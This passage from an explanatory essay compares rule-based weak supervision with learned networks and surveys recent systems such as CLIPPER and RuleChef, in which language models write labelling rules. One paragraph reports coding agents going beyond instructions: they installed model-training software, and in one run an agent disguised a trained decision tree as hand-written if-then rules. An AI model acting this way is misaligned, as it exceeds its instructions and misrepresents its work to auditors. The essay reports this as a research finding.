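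The weighted rules could serve as the final system, but they give no answer when none of them matches. A network trained on their labels receives the whole text, so it can learn from other words that tend to occur in the examples the rules label. One sentence in a medical abstract describes a patient whose muscle disease, myasthenia gravis, appeared as weakness after a dose of magnesium. None of the 33 rules for that task gave an answer for this sentence, but the network correctly identified magnesium as the cause.

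| Task | Weighted rules, F1 | Network trained on their labels, F1 | Recall, rules | Recall, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical reactions in abstracts | 33.8 | 54.1 | 21.6 | 39.2 |
| Pain reports in health records | 74.9 | 81.4 | 72.9 | 82.6 |
| Chemicals that cause diseases | 38.5 | 45.3 | 30.4 | 54.3 |
| Married couples in the news | 57.4 | 54.2 | 62.1 | 61.6 |

This comparison holds the human knowledge fixed, because the network learned from the same rules it was compared with. The network gained 7.6 points on average, mostly by finding cases that the rules had missed. The rules and the network both have learned weights, so the gain is evidence for learned features. The exception is the task on married couples, where eleven rules beat the network by 3.2 points. A network trained on hand-made labels also scored 54.2 there, so the weakness was probably in the network, not the labels.

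Labelling functions can provide labels for training a network on data that is hard to write rules for. In another experiment, 18 rules were applied to radiologists' written reports to label the accompanying chest X-rays. A network trained on the images with those labels reached an AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.76 for one trained on hand-made labels. The accounts office could similarly apply rules to OCR text to label scans, then train a network on the scans' pixels.

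Writing rules can also use time more efficiently than labelling. At a workshop, fourteen researchers, many of them new to text mining, spent 2.5 hours writing labelling functions for the married-couples task. Networks trained using these functions reached an average F1 of 30.4, compared with 20.9 for networks trained on about 2,500 hand labels, or seven hours of labelling. Invoices take longer to label than sentences, so rules should be even more attractive for them.

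The method needs plenty of unlabelled data. The four text tasks each had between about 8,000 and 226,000 possible matches. The method also doesn't guarantee that a model will transfer to new conditions. In a study of gene activity, *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (Shoeibi, Hossain and colleagues, 2026), a linear model's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the weak labels at the time point it had trained on, but only 0.01 at a later one.

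### Language models as labellers

Recent successors give some of this work to language models. *SALUS* (2026) uses weak supervision to look for wrong reference answers in benchmarks of database queries. *Extracting Dataset Mentions in Forced Displacement and FCV Documents* (2026) replaces the many combined rules with one model that proposes candidates and a stronger language model that judges each in context. *DALL* (2026) uses language models to correct labels and refine labelling functions. It does not use them as the only annotator, because their direct labels are often unreliable, though part of its evidence concerns GPT-3.5, which is much weaker than current models.

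A language model can also write the labelling functions. Lam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation*, compared several systems that generate them automatically. One of these, ALCHEMIST, has a language model write 15 short labelling programs per task. The comparison used a score that also penalises unlabelled examples. On five of nine datasets, the programs scored worse than a small network trained on only 18 to 1,800 labelled examples. On clickbait headlines, the programs labelled 64% of the examples and scored 0.53, while the network scored 0.93.

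Lam and colleagues' own system, EXPONA, did better than both on all nine. It combines keyword rules written by GPT-4.1 with about twice as many small classifiers trained on the labelled examples. Its success therefore supports combining rules with learning, but is weak evidence that model-written rules alone are enough.

### CLIPPER: one rule at a time

In weak supervision, the rules are only a means of training another model. Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, use model-written rules as the final system. Their method, CLIPPER, adapts SLIPPER, a program from 1999 that searches for rules systematically. CLIPPER keeps SLIPPER's main loop but has a language model propose the rules, by default the inexpensive Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. For a yes-or-no question, it works as follows:

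1. It starts with a default rule that answers "no" to everything, and gives more weight to the training examples that this rule gets wrong.
2. It draws up to 100 examples, favouring those with more weight, and asks the language model for one rule as a short Python function.
3. It runs the rule on all the training data and adds up p, the weight of the "yes" examples that the rule matches, and q, the weight of the "no" examples that it matches.
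4. If √p − √q is higher than for a rule that matches everything, it keeps the new rule. Otherwise it discards the rule and adjusts the default.
5. It lowers the weight of the examples that the new rule gets right, raises the weight of those it gets wrong, and returns to step 2.

With n training examples, a rule's weight in the final system is

α = ½ ln((p + ε)/(q + ε)), where ε = 1/(2n).

The small constant ε prevents a rule with no wrong matches from getting an infinite weight. To classify a new case, CLIPPER adds up the weights of the matching rules and the default, and answers "yes" if the total is positive. It doesn't call the language model at this stage.

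In one run, the task was to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The model's first rule matched married people aged 30 or over with a university degree who work at least 40 hours a week. With 250 training examples, p was 0.141 and q was 0.016, so α was ½ ln(0.143/0.018), or about 1.04. CLIPPER then multiplied the weight of each high earner the rule matched by e^(−1.04), or 0.35, and the weight of each low earner it matched by e^(1.04), or 2.8. The next sample was therefore more likely to include people the rule had missed or misjudged.

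Kumar and colleagues tested CLIPPER on tables about subjects such as credit, customer loyalty and strokes. With 1,200 training examples, and with both methods building each rule from a sample of 100, CLIPPER's average error on seven datasets was 22.5% and SLIPPER's was 23.4%. CLIPPER also did better at the other eight training sizes.

But SLIPPER can search all the data at once, which lowered its error to 22.0%. CLIPPER did better, at 21.7%, only when its prompt included the best single conditions from SLIPPER's search. With 2,000 examples, SLIPPER again had the lower error, at 21.3% to CLIPPER's 21.6%.

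Kumar and colleagues also tested CLIPPER after replacing the names of columns, categories and classes with meaningless codes such as "a01", leaving the numbers unchanged. With 250 training examples, its average error on eight datasets rose from 22.7% to 23.8%. SLIPPER, which doesn't use the meanings of names, had an average error of 23.1%, so CLIPPER's small lead seems to have depended on background knowledge. However, CLIPPER's error fell with the codes on two of the datasets.

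Background knowledge should help more with text, where a model can relate "refund" to "money back" before seeing any examples. On five spam and sentiment tasks with 750 training examples, SLIPPER had an average error of 26.0%. CLIPPER had 16.4% when its rules, like SLIPPER's, could only test whether words were present, and 14.8% when they could also use text patterns. Most of the improvement therefore came from choosing better words rather than from using text patterns.

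The model may have seen these public datasets in training. On a sixth dataset, whose labels appeared after the model's training cutoff, CLIPPER with text patterns still won, scoring 6.9% against 8.4% (lower is better). With word tests alone, it scored 9.0% and lost.

Rules can also extract values, which is closer to the accounts office's task. CLIPPER learned to find ten items, such as age, weight and sodium level, in medical notes. Its Python rules reached an F1 of 93.7 and its text patterns 90.8. Python can do arithmetic, such as converting a count given in thousands, but a text pattern can only copy and combine text. Text patterns that the researchers wrote with Claude Fable 5.1, a much stronger model, reached 95.3.

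Kumar and colleagues compared CLIPPER only with other methods that produce readable models, such as rules and small trees, and with coding agents that had to write rules. They didn't test a fine-tuned network or a language model that answers each case directly. The study is therefore evidence about how best to write rules, but it doesn't show that rules perform as well as a current network.

### RuleChef and the missing baselines

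*RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026), a slightly earlier study, includes some of those comparisons. In it, a language model writes rules, in the form of text patterns, from labelled examples. A program then groups the rules' errors by type and prompts the model to repair them. It accepts a repair only if F1 doesn't fall, or precision rises, on examples held back for this purpose.

Kovács and colleagues tested RuleChef on bank customers' questions, which fall into five categories. Kumar and colleagues later tested CLIPPER on the same task. Each study used 200 test questions.

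| System | Study | Questions right |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, prompted directly | Kovács | 98.0% |
| Pretrained network, no training on the task | Kovács | 96.5% |
| Pretrained features, learned weights | Kovács | 95.0% |
| CLIPPER, 200 training questions | Kumar | 92.0% |
| RuleChef | Kovács | 61.0% |

RuleChef was right 97.6% of the time when it gave an answer, but its rules matched only 62.5% of the questions. In Kumar and colleagues' own runs, it got about 60% right after training on 200 questions. CLIPPER is clearly the better rule writer here, but it did worse than all three systems that use a pretrained model to answer. The studies used different language models and training samples, so the three-point gap between CLIPPER and the learned weights is only a rough comparison.

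Neither study fine-tuned a network on the same examples that its rule writer received. The closest comparison is on finding personal information in court decisions. RuleChef's 22 patterns found 71.9% of it with a precision of 73.8%, while a fine-tuned network's published results are 91.9% found and a precision of 83.6%. The network was trained on 1,013 full documents, and RuleChef on 1,000 short passages.

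### Too many rules to write, or patterns that rules can't express

The old argument against rules was that people can't write enough of them and that rules can't express the pattern. A language model weakens the first objection. In the invoice example, templates that took an hour each were worth writing for about 510 suppliers, who sent 70% of the invoices. Suppose a model drafts each template and a clerk checks it in six minutes, the time it takes to type in two invoices. A template then saves the time spent checking it within a year if the supplier sends at least two invoices, so the office could cover about 5,100 suppliers and 93% of its invoices. But the model would have to write many of these templates from only one or two samples, which may not contain the supplier's exceptions.

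A program can compute anything that a network can, because a network is itself a program. The complaint that rules can't express what a network can therefore applies only to rules short enough for a person to read and check.

RuleChef's results on court decisions show this limit fairly well. The model's first set of rules scored an F1 of 74.2 on dates, quantities and case numbers, which have recognisable formats, but 7.4 on people, organisations, places and other types defined by meaning. The best later versions reached 83.5 and 47.8 respectively. Prompting the language model directly scored 57.4 on the types defined by meaning, but lower than the rules on those with recognisable formats. One learned rule matched a list of institutions that included the bare word "Parliament", and only 47% of its matches were right. A longer list wouldn't help much, because whether a word names an organisation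 depends on the sentence.

However, a low score for one set of rules doesn't prove that rules can't do better. RuleChef scored low on the bank questions, but CLIPPER got 92% right with rules on the same kind of text.

### Running cost, auditing and correction

Rules run far faster than a language model. RuleChef's patterns took 0.6 milliseconds per passage of court text, compared with about 1,500 for prompting the language model and 190 for a smaller extraction network. At those speeds, 100,000 passages would take one minute with the patterns and 42 hours with the language model. Writing the patterns took about 12 minutes and fewer than 20 calls to the model. CLIPPER cost about $0.04 per training run on a table, while four of the general coding agents cost between $0.39 and $1.02.

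An office that already uses a language model can use rules for easy cases and keep the model for difficult ones. RuleChef can learn these rules from the model's past answers, without human labels. After learning from 50 answers to banking questions, its rules could replace 48% of the calls to the model, with 96% precision. This would nearly halve the running cost, though the rules would also reproduce mistakes in the model's answers.

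Rules are easier to audit only when there are few of them. CLIPPER's rule set for a table typically had 5 to 14 rules, and a person can trace a decision by adding up the weights of the rules that matched. Some sets had as many as 74. CLIPPER typically needed about 82 lines of code to extract a single medical item, so ten items would take around 800.

Readable rules also don't show how they were produced. Kumar and colleagues asked coding agents to write if-then rules by examining the data. In 10 of 24 runs, an agent running the model Sol installed software for training conventional models. In one of those runs, the agent trained a decision tree and copied its branches into the answer as ordinary if-then rules. When the researchers prohibited this, Sol's average error rose from 20.7% to 22.9%. An auditor with only the finished rules could check what they do, but not whether the agent had followed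 its instructions.

Correcting a rule can be quick. RuleChef's pattern for quantities also matched case numbers such as "1432/03", so Kovács and colleagues wrote a sentence telling the model never to match that format, and one sentence about each of two other rules. The model repaired all three rules with two calls in 92 seconds. F1 rose from 5.7 to 35.6 for quantities, from 45.4 to 48.8 for codes and from 53.4 to 54.0 for people. A network would usually need retraining, because it has no single line to edit.

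F1 for demographic details, which nobody had mentioned, fell from 40.4 to 37.7 after the repair. The drop could be a side effect of the repair or chance, since scores vary by about three points between runs. The accounts office would still need to rerun all its test invoices after each correction, whether a person or a model had made it.
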